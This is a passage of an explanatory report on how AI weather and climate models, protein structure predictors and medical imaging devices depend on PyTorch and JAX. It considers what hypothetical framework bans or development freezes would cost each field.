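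Google followed it with two ensemble models, GenCast and FGN, and now calls the line WeatherNext. In August 2026 Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) announced the open release of a cyclone model that the company says can give an extra day of warning. WeatherNext 3 followed on 3 September, and Google uses it in Search, Maps and its Gemini assistant. The abstract of *WeatherNext 3* describes hourly forecasts, with surface conditions on a 0.1-degree grid, about as fine as that of IFS. The model also takes in recent satellite data directly, so it can start a new forecast every hour without waiting for an analysis.

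The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) built its first operational learned weather models by further training Google's GraphCast on NOAA's own analyses. It launched them in December 2025 (insideHPC, *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, 2025). AIGFS, which produces a single forecast, uses 0.3% of the computing that the physics model GFS needs and finishes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes. AIGEFS, an ensemble of 31 learned forecasts, uses 9% of the computing of its physics counterpart. NOAA also combines the 31 learned forecasts with 31 physics forecasts, and this hybrid is more accurate than either ensemble alone on most measures.

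When NOAA launched the learned ensemble, it said the system added 18 to 24 hours of useful forecast, but later in the same announcement called its skill comparable to that of the physics ensemble. NOAA's verification page, *NCEP AIGEFS/HGEFS Operational Verification*, puts the gain at a day. For the single forecast, NOAA (2026) reports a statistically significant improvement over GFS in the large-scale pressure pattern, measured with the agency's standard verification software. AIGFS at first made hurricanes too weak, much as AIFS did. The National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Global Forecast System (AIGFS) upgrade (v1.1)* (2026) announces a version from 27 July that trains on a different error measure, which improves forecasts of hurricane intensity and reduces blurring.

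NOAA has since moved its newer global model from JAX to PyTorch by adopting Anemoi, according to its *What is Project EAGLE?* The agency pretrained the new system on 45 years of ERA5 before tuning it to American analyses, and it expects its future models to use Anemoi as well. The change suggests that a weather service can replace one framework with another in a year or so. It is little evidence of whether a service could do without frameworks, since JAX and PyTorch both offer automatic differentiation and fast GPU code.

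The American decision also makes more weather services depend on the same software. Twelve European national services, including those of Germany, France and Britain, already share Anemoi with ECMWF, according to ECMWF (2026). AICON and Norway's regional model Bris both use it. A restriction on PyTorch would therefore affect most of Europe's public learned forecasts and the next American ones at the same time.

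### What would still run

Without any deep learning framework, ECMWF could still assimilate observations, run IFS and its ensemble, and produce reanalyses. Physics models, data assimilation and ensembles are the main work of its supercomputer in Bologna, which also runs a growing number of AI applications (ECMWF, 2026). The centre considers the physics ensemble indispensable for fine detail and for processes that couple the air with the ocean, ice and land.

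The learned models, by contrast, could not run as they do now without the physics ones. AIFS starts every forecast from the IFS analysis, and NOAA's learned ensemble starts from the physics ensemble's initial conditions. ERA5 is a product of IFS, and so is its successor, ERA6. ECMWF has begun producing ERA6, which will cover more than 75 years, and expects to publish the first part towards the end of 2027, according to its *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026).

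The 2026 upgrade showed how closely AIFS is tied to IFS. ECMWF planned a new version of IFS whose analyses differed somewhat from the old ones. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20% when staff started the existing AIFS from the new analyses. The network had learned the patterns of the old analyses, including their errors. Staff then trained AIFS further on several months of test data from the new system, which removed the added error except for a small amount in the Arctic. Both systems therefore went live on the same day.

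A trained weather model therefore goes out of date when the physics model improves. If a rule let a weather service run its trained model but not retrain it, the service would have to either issue forecasts from an outdated model or stop upgrading its physics model. ECMWF plans another IFS upgrade for the second quarter of 2027 and a further one after its next supercomputer arrives.

| Task | Software | Under a development freeze | Under a framework ban |
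|---|---|---|---|
| Analyses, simulations and reanalyses | Mostly Fortran | No change | No change |
| Running a finished AIFS | PyTorch | Continues on chips that the frozen version supports | Needs a licence or a rewrite in other software |
| Retraining AIFS after an IFS upgrade | PyTorch | Continues on the same chips | Stops without a licence, so errors grow with each upgrade |
| Forecasting directly from observations | PyTorch | Research continues with existing tools | Stops without a licence |

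The last row describes a project that could reverse the dependence. ECMWF has built a version of AIFS called AI-DOP that trains on observations alone, without an analysis or reanalysis. It steps through the latest 30 hours of observations in six-hour windows and forecasts from there. The centre connected it to live data over the past year, and forecasts can now appear within minutes of the newest observations. It is still a prototype and uses data from only some of the available instruments. If it matures, weather services could forecast without the Fortran systems, and a framework ban would then harm them much more than it would now. They would be unwise to retire those systems while governments are still debating such a ban.

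### What forecasters and the public would lose

Giving up the learned models would shorten useful forecasts by roughly half a day to a day, going by the figures from ECMWF and NOAA. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, estimated that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been improving by about one day per decade. At that rate, the loss would undo five to ten years of progress. The estimate is rough, since the gain varies by region and variable, and the physics models would keep improving. It also excludes local downpours and storm intensity, for which forecasters still rely on the physics models.

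Forecasts would also take longer without learned models, though not by as much as the models' speed suggests. A learned model runs in minutes, but forecasters still have to wait for the observations to arrive and for the analysis that combines them. The larger saving is in computing, which allows bigger ensembles. With 51 forecasts, an event with a 1% chance of happening will be missing from all of them about 60% of the time. With a thousand forecasts it should appear in about ten, enough for a usable estimate of the risk. In *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*, ECMWF says that AIFS ENS runs on a single GPU in under a minute and raises the prospect of much larger ensembles. The operational ensemble still has 51 members, so forecasters would mostly lose an improvement they are about to get.

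Countries without supercomputers would lose the ability to run their own forecasts. ECMWF's *Forecast-in-a-Box* (2026) describes a pilot in which Malawi's weather service is testing the package of that name, which runs learned models on machines like desktop computers. The staff run a variant of Norway's Bris model that its developers tuned for Africa. The package starts its forecasts from ECMWF's open data, and all its models come from Anemoi. Agriculture employs 80% of Malawi's workforce, and the country suffers droughts, floods and cyclones.

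Without the package, Malawi could still download forecasts that ECMWF makes in Italy, but it would lose control over the forecasts, the option of tuning a model with local records, and the local expertise that the pilot is meant to build. It is unclear how much accuracy it would lose. The Norwegian project manager calls the model good enough for a pilot, and the partners are still finding out how well a model from one region works in another.

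### Climate emulators

A climate model must simulate decades or centuries without new observations to correct it. Small errors that would not matter in a ten-day forecast can accumulate until the simulated planet dries out or heats up without a physical cause. Climate modelers also want to study conditions nobody has observed, such as an atmosphere with twice as much carbon dioxide.

Climate emulators learn from the output of physics-based climate models. The best-known family, ACE, comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, and runs on PyTorch. Like AIFS, it advances the atmosphere in six-hour steps, but it uses a coarser grid of about 100 km and takes sea surface temperature as given. Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2023) reported that the first version stayed stable for a simulated century and used about a hundredth of the energy of the model it imitated. Their second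 version, *ACE2* (2024), conserves total dry air mass and total moisture exactly, because the last steps of the network adjust the output so that both totals balance. It simulates about 1,500 years per day of computing.

That speed lets researchers simulate the same century hundreds of times, where they once managed only a handful, so they can distinguish a change in the climate from chance variation. European researchers are also building a climate emulator under the European Commission's Destination Earth programme, using the same Anemoi pipeline as AIFS, according to ECMWF's *Powering the AI weather revolution*.

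An emulator needs a framework for training and a physics model to learn from. A ban on frameworks would therefore remove the emulators but leave the physics models untouched. Nearly all the climate projections that governments use still come from physics models, so the immediate loss would be smaller for climate than for weather.

### NeuralGCM and other hybrids

Hybrid models keep the equations and learn only the parts that the equations leave out. Stephan Hoyer's group at Google tried this first on fluid flow, with JAX-CFD, a program written in JAX. The Next Platform reports that the group tested purely learned models, physics with learned corrections, and physics with learned components, and found that the purely learned models generalised poorly. The best hybrid did 150 times as much arithmetic as an ordinary solver on the same grid but took only 12 times as long, because accelerators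 are very fast at the kind of arithmetic neural networks use. It could reach the same accuracy on a much coarser grid, which made it 80 times faster overall.

NeuralGCM applies the idea to the whole atmosphere. Its solver for the large-scale equations of air flow is written in JAX (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2024, *Neural general circulation models for weather and climate*). For each vertical column of air, a neural network computes the effects of clouds, radiation and turbulence, which ordinary models calculate with hand-made formulas. The training program runs the solver and network together for a few simulated hours or days, compares the result with ERA5, and passes the error backwards through both. It resembles the program that found the conductivity of the metal rod, with a neural network in place of the single number *k*.

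Earlier attempts trained the network alone and then inserted it into a Fortran model. The combined models often became unstable, because the network's training had not included the errors that it and the solver would produce together. Training the two jointly requires derivatives of the solver, which JAX computes from the solver's own code. Without JAX or something like it, a group would have to write and maintain an adjoint by hand, as ECMWF did for 4D-Var, and then connect it to a network. A few large centres could do that, but a university group probably could not. Hybrids therefore depend on the frameworks more deeply than emulators do, since the framework also differentiates the physics.

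NeuralGCM's ensemble forecasts are about as accurate as those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for up to 15 days ahead, and when given sea temperatures, the model can track the climate of recent decades. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers forecasts of the monsoon's arrival, based on a blend of NeuralGCM, AIFS and historical rainfall records.

### Do learned models hold in a warmer climate?

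Learned weather models mostly still work for short forecasts in a warmer climate. In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) started three of these models from the output of a climate simulation for a world 2.9 degrees warmer. All three still forecast skilfully, which suggests that the motions that shape the weather over a few days change little with warming. But two of them drifted towards the colder climate of their training data, which is a minor problem in a ten-day forecast but would make a century-long simulation useless.

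Kochkov and colleagues gave NeuralGCM a harder test by raising the sea temperature everywhere. With the sea one or two degrees warmer, the atmosphere responded roughly as it does in physics models, but at four degrees the simulation drifted. They conclude that the model does not extrapolate to substantially different climates. It drifted despite keeping the equations of motion, presumably because clouds and radiation respond most strongly to warming, and the network learned those from past data.

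The other way to prepare a model for a warmer climate is to train it on simulations of one. *ACE2-SOM* (Clark et al., 2024) joined the ACE2 emulator to a simple ocean model and trained it on physics simulations with several levels of carbon dioxide. The emulator was accurate for climates that had settled at a new carbon dioxide level, including a level not used in training, and it reproduced the pattern of warming and the increase in extreme rain. It did worse while the climate was changing. After a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide, its atmosphere reached the new state far too quickly and violated conservation of energy in the process.

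An emulator can interpolate between climates that a physics model has already simulated, which extends the set of simulations with much less computing than running the physics model again. Nobody has yet shown that an emulator can be trusted for a climate outside that set. Without deep learning frameworks, climate scientists would thus still have the physics models, which they trust most, but would lose the emulators that save them computing time.

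### Climate models on GPUs, without a framework

Some physics-based models run on the same chips as neural networks without using PyTorch or JAX. MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, has forecast on GPUs since 2016, first with a model called COSMO and since 2024 with ICON, which the German weather service helped to develop. ICON's programmers mark loops in the Fortran code with special comments, and a compiler turns those loops into GPU instructions. The US Department of Energy's laboratories instead wrote their global atmosphere model, SCREAM, in C++ with Kokkos, a library that lets one program run on chips from different makers. Taylor, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) ran SCREAM on the Frontier supercomputer with cells about 3 km wide, small enough to simulate large storm clouds directly. It completed more than a simulated year per day of computing.

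These models depend on the lower part of the software stack, including the chipmakers' compilers and drivers, and on the chips themselves. Neither a framework ban nor a development freeze limited to PyTorch and JAX would affect SCREAM. Limits on large clusters might, because Frontier would be subject to the inspections in MIRI's draft, and the Senate's data center moratorium could block upgrades to such a machine. For this kind of climate research, the existing proposals matter more than a framework ban, which nobody has yet proposed.

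## How does protein structure prediction depend on the frameworks?

Weather services can fall back on numerical simulation, but biologists who predict protein structures have no comparable computational method. Without the frameworks, most of them would have to return to laboratory work that can take months or years per structure. However, they have already published hundreds of millions of predictions, which anyone can read without a framework.

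### How AlphaFold 2 works

A protein is a chain of amino acids, usually a few hundred long, that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein can bind to, and so what it does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but the shape is much harder to find. By 2021, laboratories had determined the structures of about 100,000 distinct proteins but knew the sequences of billions (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*).

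One way to predict a protein's shape is to simulate the forces between its atoms, but this takes too much computation for most proteins. The other is to compare versions of the protein that evolved in related species. For example, the 10th amino acid might have a positive charge and the 45th a negative one in one species, with the charges reversed in another. If many relatives show this pattern, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because a mutation at one would have favoured a compensating mutation at the other.

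AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, first uses ordinary search programs to find evolutionary relatives of the protein in databases of billions of sequences and line them up. This step needs no neural network and runs on CPUs. The neural network then works on two tables. One holds the aligned sequences, and the other, called the pair representation, holds a list of numbers for every pair of amino acids. These numbers come to describe how the two amino acids are positioned relative to each other.

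A stack of 48 blocks, the Evoformer, updates both tables. Its main operation is attention, in which each entry takes a weighted average of information from the others. The weight that entry i gives to entry j is proportional to

exp(q_i · k_j / √d + b_ij)

where q_i and k_j are lists of d numbers that the network computes from the two entries. Language models use the same formula to set how much each word draws on the words before it. In AlphaFold, b_ij comes from the pair table, so the current guess about the shape affects which amino acids influence each other. In a typical language model, b_ij is zero for earlier words and minus infinity for later ones, which hides them. PyTorch has one attention function that covers both cases.

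Other operations are specific to geometry. If amino acids A and B are 5 ångströms apart, and B and C are also 5 apart, then A and C can be at most 10 apart. The network therefore updates its representation of each pair of amino acids using the other two pairs in each triangle that contains it.

A structure module then treats each amino acid as a small rigid body with a position and an orientation. They all start at the same point, and rounds of attention move and rotate them into place. The program runs the whole network four times, feeding each result into the next run. At the end, OpenMM, a conventional simulation package, corrects chemically impossible features such as bonds of the wrong length.

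DeepMind trained the network on the Protein Data Bank (PDB), the public archive of protein structures determined in laboratories. Automatic differentiation makes it routine to pass the error in the final atom positions back through the structure module and the Evoformer during training. DeepMind also hid parts of the aligned sequences and trained the network to fill them in, a technique from Google's language model BERT. Training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips.

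AlphaFold 2 entered the 2020 round of CASP, a contest in which groups predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms. The next best group, which also used neural networks, had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

### What AlphaFold 3 changed

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that processes the aligned sequences much less than AlphaFold 2 did. It does most of its computation on the pair table, in a stack of 48 blocks called the pairformer.

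A diffusion module, the kind of network behind many image generators, replaces the structure module. During training, the software adds random noise to the atom positions of a known structure, and the network learns to recover the original positions. To make a prediction, it starts from random positions and removes the noise step by step. Every atom is a point with coordinates, so a drug molecule needs no special rules. However, the model sometimes produces a neat structure for a stretch of protein that has no fixed shape. DeepMind reduced this problem by adding predictions from an earlier AlphaFold, which showed such stretches as long loose loops, to the training data.

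| Step | Software | Framework features shared with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and aligning related sequences | Ordinary search programs | None |
| Evoformer or pairformer | Neural network | Attention, matrix products, compilation |
| Structure module (AlphaFold 2) | Neural network | Attention, with points in space added |
| Diffusion module (AlphaFold 3) | Neural network | Attention, in a transformer |
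| Final clean-up (AlphaFold 2) | OpenMM | None |
| Training | Framework and accelerators | Automatic differentiation, many chips working in parallel |

### Which tools run on which framework

DeepMind released the code of AlphaFold 2 and 3 in JAX. Most other well-known tools use PyTorch, including OpenFold, from a consortium of universities and companies; Boltz, which began at MIT; and Protenix, from TikTok's owner ByteDance. The Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington also used PyTorch to write RFdiffusion and ProteinMPNN, its best-known programs for designing new proteins.

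The PyTorch tools matter partly because AlphaFold 3 is not fully open. Researchers have to obtain its parameters from Google DeepMind and accept the terms of use, according to the ethics statement of *Blitz* (2026), a paper on speeding up such models. Protenix has no such condition. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports ByteDance's claim that its Protenix-v1, released in February 2026, was the first open model to beat AlphaFold 3 across varied benchmarks when both had the same training cutoff and model scale.

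DeepMind has since dissolved the AlphaFold team. Randolph (2026) reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the database and prediction server remain available and that outside researchers had already reproduced and extended much of the work. Open development of structure prediction models now depends mainly on PyTorch.

### The leading systems of 2026

In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of DeepMind, announced IsoDDE, a closed system that it says is far more accurate than AlphaFold 3. The leading open systems include ESMFold2, from the nonprofit research institute Biohub, and OpenDDE, from Aureka AI Research. Of the open systems, ESMFold2 is built most like a chatbot, because it uses a language model that Biohub trained on protein sequences instead of text.

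OpenDDE's developers tested several systems on antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to grip its targets and the basis of many modern drugs. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* (2026) describes a test set of 164 newly published antibody-target complexes, chosen to have little similarity to older structures. A prediction counts as correct if its DockQ score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the two proteins fit together, exceeds 0.23. OpenDDE got 66.4% right, ESMFold2 51.0%, Protenix-v1 50.0%, Boltz-1 25.0%, OpenFold3 21.9% and Chai-1 16.7%.

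OpenDDE's developers built the test and compared their model with Boltz-1 and Protenix-v1, although both had successors by then. The abstract puts OpenDDE level with IsoDDE, but the paper's analysis of scale still shows a gap between them. The large differences among the older open models are probably real, but the exact size of OpenDDE's lead is less certain. Each system generates several candidate structures and has to choose one. If OpenDDE had always chosen its best candidate, it would have scored 80.1%.

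In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych (2025) reports that most groups in the 2024 round of CASP, an independent contest, built on some version of AlphaFold, and that in most categories the best group did only slightly better than AlphaFold alone. A team from Nankai University and the supercomputing centre in Tianjin took several first places in the 2026 round. Its software runs several prediction engines in parallel and then selects among their candidates, according to Mao and Yang (2026) of the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

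Training these systems takes much more computing than AlphaFold 2 did. OpenDDE used 400 NVIDIA A100s for six weeks and 64 newer chips for another week, a total of about 414,000 chip-hours. That is at most about 5 × 10²³ operations, which is well within the range where MIRI's draft treaty requires approval. One AlphaFold 2 training run would have been below that range.

### Looking up, running and training

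A biologist who wants the shape of a known protein can usually download a prediction instead of running a model. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* offers more than 260 million predictions for free, and more than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used it, according to Isomorphic Labs. The predictions are files of atom coordinates that ordinary viewing programs can open, so they would remain usable even under a framework ban, unless a government banned the files too.

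The database doesn't include proteins from newly discovered viruses or newly designed proteins. It also can't show how a protein binds to a drug candidate that chemists have just made. To predict these structures, a biologist has to run a model, which needs a framework but not much hardware. AlphaFold 2 takes about a minute to predict the structure of a protein of 384 amino acids on one NVIDIA V100, a chip from 2017. Antibodies need more computation, because AlphaFold 3's best prediction keeps improving with repeated runs, up to a thousand.

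Large complexes are also difficult because they need a lot of memory. AlphaFold 2's memory use grows roughly with the square of the protein's length, and a V100 with 16 GB can handle about 1,300 amino acids. OpenDDE's developers are working with NVIDIA on software that splits one complex across several GPUs, much as ECMWF does when it trains AIFS. Component control could therefore affect biologists who only want to run a finished model.

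Protein design blurs the distinction between running a model and training one, because it can use finished models and still compute gradients. Escalante, an American startup, starts with a random sequence and feeds it to a set of finished models that score properties such as stability and binding to a target. The software then differentiates the combined score with respect to the sequence, changes the sequence slightly to improve the score, and repeats. *How JAX on TPU is helping Escalante advance AI-driven protein design* (Kilaru, 2025) reports that the company generates 1,000 to 50,000 designs per job, rents 2,000 to 4,000 TPUs for about half an hour, and tests about ten designs in the laboratory.

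This needs automatic differentiation as much as training does, even though none of the models' parameters change. If a government allowed only software that runs trained models forwards, Escalante's method would be impossible. RFdiffusion, which generates designs by removing noise, would mostly still work.

| Use | Scale limit | Component control | Development freeze | Framework ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
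| Looking up a structure | No change | No change | No change | Continues, but new predictions stop without a licence |
| Running a released model | No change for a single GPU | Very large complexes may need a licence | Continues on chips that the frozen version supports | Needs a licence or a rewrite in other software |
| Designing proteins with derivatives | Large jobs may have to run in monitored data centres | Little change | Continues on the same chips | Stops without a licence |
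| Training a new model | Runs the size of AlphaFold 2 continue, and larger ones may need approval | Training on hundreds of GPUs may need a licence | Continues with existing tools | Stops without a licence |

A development freeze would harm protein structure prediction gradually. OpenDDE already relies on special NVIDIA kernels, and *Custom computing for the next generation of protein design* (Institute for Protein Design, 2026) describes the institute's work with NVIDIA to speed up its own tools. The freeze could stop that work if it covered kernels as well as PyTorch.

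### The laboratory as a fallback

The two main experimental methods are X-ray crystallography and cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM). Crystallographers grow a crystal of the protein and work out the structure from how the crystal scatters X-rays, but some proteins never form usable crystals. In cryo-EM, researchers freeze a thin film of the protein in solution, photograph many thousands of copies with an electron microscope, and combine the images into a three-dimensional map.

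Jumper and colleagues write that determining a single structure by experiment takes months to years. The American branch of the PDB assumes an average of about $100,000 per structure when it estimates the cost of replacing its archive. At that price, the proteins in the AlphaFold database would cost about $26 trillion to determine. Nobody would determine them all, since most are of little interest, but a laboratory that needs 20 structures could predict them in an afternoon on one GPU instead of spending $2 million on experiments. This comparison somewhat overstates the value of the predictions, because a model only estimates the structure that an experiment would measure.

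Experimenters now use deep learning too. X-ray detectors record the brightness of each scattered ray but not its phase, which crystallographers need to reconstruct the protein. They often take approximate phases from a similar structure, and they can now use an AlphaFold prediction when no laboratory has solved one. In cryo-EM, the PyTorch program Topaz finds the copies of the protein in the images, and ModelAngelo, also written in PyTorch, builds an atomic model into the finished map. Without a framework, researchers would go back to older techniques such as adding heavy atoms to the crystal or building models by hand. These are slower, but laboratories used them to solve most of the 100,000 structures that AlphaFold was trained on.

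Older computational methods work best when a laboratory has already solved the structure of a closely related protein, which then serves as a template. *Dream-Folding-Bench*, by Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), provides some recent evidence of how well prediction works without a specialised network. In the benchmark, 12 general-purpose coding agents predicted structures from the 2024 CASP round without any auxiliary neural networks. The score was GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many amino acids lie close to their true positions. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 56.9 with access to databases of sequences and structures and 24.1 without.

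With the databases, the agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins that had a close template, but scored less than half as much as AlphaFold 3 where a search found none. Feedback from a conventional physics force field and from Rosetta, a long-established modelling package, identified the better of two attempts barely more often than guessing would. This suggests that physics-based prediction would be a poor substitute. The agents are frontier AI and run on the same software stack as the specialised models, so they could not replace those models under a framework ban. But a ban that removed the agents and spared the specialised models would do little harm to structure prediction at present.

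### Has it changed drug discovery?

Some drug researchers think predicted structures have mattered less to medicine than the publicity suggests. The chemist Derek Lowe argued in 2022 that finding a protein's structure seldom holds a drug project back. Most candidates fail later, in clinical trials, because they harm patients or don't help them enough, and researchers can learn little about either from a protein's structure.

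The models are also weakest where drug designers need them most. AlphaFold 3 produces one static shape even for proteins that move, and in a standard test 4.4% of its predictions had errors in handedness, the property that distinguishes a molecule from its mirror image. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of the protein complexes in the 2024 CASP round were very hard to predict, especially those of antibodies with their targets, and that each group got only about a quarter of the hard ones right. Isomorphic Labs, which has a commercial interest in praising AlphaFold, concedes that structures alone were not enough for real drug discovery programmes.

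Isomorphic Labs says its newer model, IsoDDE, predicts not only structure but also how strongly a molecule will bind, and that its binding predictions are more accurate than those of the best physics-based methods. The company also says IsoDDE more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the drug-binding cases least like the training data. These are the company's own results, and outsiders cannot run the system.

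ESMFold2 offers better evidence, because the model is open and its developers tested the designs in a laboratory. They designed proteins to bind five targets in cancer and immunology. Biohub (2026) reports that 36 to 88% of the small designs bound, depending on the target, as did 15 to 29% of the designs derived from antibodies. The computer search took days. Developing a preclinical candidate typically takes three to four years, but much of that time goes to work that a protein still needs after it has been shown to bind in a dish.

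On this evidence, a framework ban would slow drug development mainly in the early search for molecules that bind to a target. Clinical trials, which account for most of a drug's cost, would take as long as they do now. Basic biology would lose more, because there the structure itself is often the result researchers want.

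## How does medical imaging depend on the frameworks?

Hospitals depend on deep learning frameworks less directly than weather services and biology laboratories do. A manufacturer needs a framework to develop software that analyzes scans, but the finished product can often run without one. If the software disappeared, radiologists could still read the scans themselves. The manufacturer needs the framework again when the product has to change, for example because the software performs poorly on images from a hospital's new scanner.

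### Training a network to outline a tumour

Before radiotherapy, doctors outline the tumour and the organs around it on a scan, so that the beam hits the tumour and avoids the organs. Software for this task, known as segmentation, labels every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) as tumour, lung, heart and so on. Most segmentation networks are based on U-Net, a 2015 design. The first half of a U-Net applies convolutions and shrinks the scan in stages, which leaves a coarse picture of the large structures. The second half enlarges this picture, and shortcut connections from the first half restore the fine detail.

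The hard part of building a segmentation network used to be choosing its settings, such as how many layers to use and how large a block of the scan to process at once. Fabian Isensee and colleagues at the German Cancer Research Center automated these choices in nnU-Net, which runs on PyTorch, according to *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation* (2019). A hospital supplies scans that doctors have already outlined, and nnU-Net uses fixed rules to choose most of the settings from them.

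nnU-Net then sets up as many as three versions. One reads the scan slice by slice, one works in three dimensions at full resolution, and one makes a rough three-dimensional outline that a second network refines. *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2025) describes the next step, in which nnU-Net trains each version five times, holds back a different fifth of the scans each time, and keeps whichever version or combination does best.

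The loss combines cross-entropy with the Dice score. Cross-entropy scores each voxel separately, which works poorly for small tumours. If a tumour fills 1,000 of 10 million voxels, a network that labels every voxel healthy is right on 99.99% of them. The Dice score corrects for this. It is twice the overlap between the predicted and actual tumour regions, divided by the sum of their sizes, so that network scores zero. A network that marks 800 voxels as tumour, 720 of them correctly, scores 2 × 720 / (1,000 + 800) = 0.8.

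The procedure trains up to 20 networks. Even if each took two days on an NVIDIA A100, the total would be at most about 10²¹ operations, a tenth of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty starts to require approval.

Developers who want more control use MONAI, which *MONAI* (2022) describes as a PyTorch-based framework for healthcare. It adds parts that PyTorch lacks, such as functions for reading hospital image files and ready-made networks for three-dimensional scans. Its maintainers include NVIDIA, the US National Institutes of Health, the Mayo Clinic and more than 30 other institutions, and the project tells developers that there is "no new framework to learn". A ban on PyTorch would therefore stop work with both nnU-Net and MONAI.

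### From PyTorch to the hospital

After training, the developer has Python code and a file of parameters. Many manufacturers then export the model. PyTorch runs the network once on a sample scan, records each operation, and writes the operations and parameters to a single file, often in the ONNX format. The file contains nothing for computing derivatives, since the product will not be trained further.

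In the hospital, an inference engine such as Microsoft's ONNX Runtime or NVIDIA's TensorRT loads the file and runs it with its own kernels. Neither engine needs PyTorch. The manufacturer also has to write ordinary code that rescales each scan, feeds it to the network in blocks, and turns the output into an outline.

IRISeg, from the surgical robot company Intuitive Surgical, is one finished product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2025) cleared the current version in December 2025. Its network takes a CT scan of a kidney and gives each voxel four probabilities, for kidney tissue, artery, vein and the channels that collect urine. The software applies a cut-off to turn these into outlines, which the user has to correct by hand. The software runs on a general-purpose computer.

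Other products may bring PyTorch into hospitals. According to MONAI, its deployment tools can package any trained PyTorch model and the software it depends on into a container, a single bundle that runs on a hospital server. NVIDIA's *Siemens Healthineers Adopts MONAI Deploy for Medical Imaging AI* reports that Siemens Healthineers, one of the largest makers of scanners, uses these tools.

Under a framework ban, the maker of such a container would have to get a licence or export the model. Exporting usually takes little work, but it requires PyTorch, so manufacturers would have to do it before the ban took effect.

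### How many devices there are

The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries after its September 2026 update, 1,230 of them (76%) in radiology, according to Mesko (2026), *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA authorised 18 of the listed devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025. Mesko also reports that none of the listed devices uses generative AI or a large language model, so almost all are narrow AI.

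The FDA's list is an imperfect guide to dependence on frameworks. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) explains that the FDA compiles it by searching authorisation summaries for AI-related terms, which misses some devices. The list also includes products older than the frameworks, the earliest being a 1995 system for rechecking Pap smears. But only 42 entries date from before 2016, and most of the later radiology products probably contain networks trained in a framework. The list doesn't record which framework was used or whether the product still contains it.

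### Changing a device after authorisation

A model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it, because the scans change when hospitals replace scanners, adjust their settings or treat different patients. AI Contouring, which the FDA (2026) cleared in July for the radiotherapy equipment maker Varian, has separate networks for different parts of the body. Varian tested the pelvis networks on MRI scans from Siemens, GE and Philips machines, but the brain networks only on scans from Siemens and GE machines. If a hospital that uses the brain networks bought a Philips scanner, Varian would have to test them on the new images and might have to retrain them.

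Retraining a device's network is subject to FDA rules. About 96% of the listed devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. After that, the manufacturer must file a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in what the device is for. In its letter to Varian, the FDA adds that manufacturers must review, approve and document design changes whether or not they need a new submission. Intuitive had to file a new 510(k) to let IRISeg users outline MRI scans by hand, although the network had not changed, but it could reuse the earlier tests of the network.

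In December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on predetermined change control plans, which let manufacturers make changes to AI devices that the FDA has authorised in advance, without a new submission. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and what their effects might be. For instance, a plan might let Varian retrain its brain networks on Philips scans and release the result if the Dice scores on a fixed set of test scans did not fall. IntuitionLabs cites a count in which 30 of 295 AI devices cleared in 2025, about 10%, had such a plan. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the agency has put AI among its guidance priorities for fiscal 2027, so the rules could still change.

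The plans assume that the manufacturer can retrain its models, and some hospitals' own projects also assume that models can be retrained. MONAI's *Mayo Clinic* page lists capabilities including on-demand training in clinical settings, continuous learning, and federated learning, in which several hospitals train one model without pooling their scans. All three need automatic differentiation, which an inference engine doesn't provide.

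Changing the framework would be a fairly small problem for an authorised device, as long as the model's parameters stay the same. The old and new frameworks would round numbers slightly differently, so a voxel with a probability of 0.50001 in one might get 0.49999 in the other and fall below the 0.5 cut-off. Usually this would change a few voxels at the edge of an outline. The manufacturer would repeat its tests and document the change, but would probably not need a new 510(k).

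If the manufacturer had to retrain the model in different software, the parameters would change and the result would in effect be a new model. The manufacturer would probably need to make a new submission to the FDA unless a change control plan covered the retraining. The median AI device cleared in 2025 took 142 days from submission to clearance, and a framework ban could cause many manufacturers to submit at the same time. If a third of the listed devices needed a new submission, the FDA would receive about 540, compared with the 335 devices it authorised in 2025.

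| Task | Under a development freeze | Under a framework ban |
|---|---|---|
| Reading scans with an exported model | No change | No change, if the ban spares inference engines |
| Reading scans with PyTorch packed into the product | Continues, but security fixes may stop | Needs a licence or an exported model |
| Retraining for a new scanner | Continues with existing tools | Stops without a licence |
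| Developing a new product | Continues on chips that the frozen version supports | Stops without a licence |

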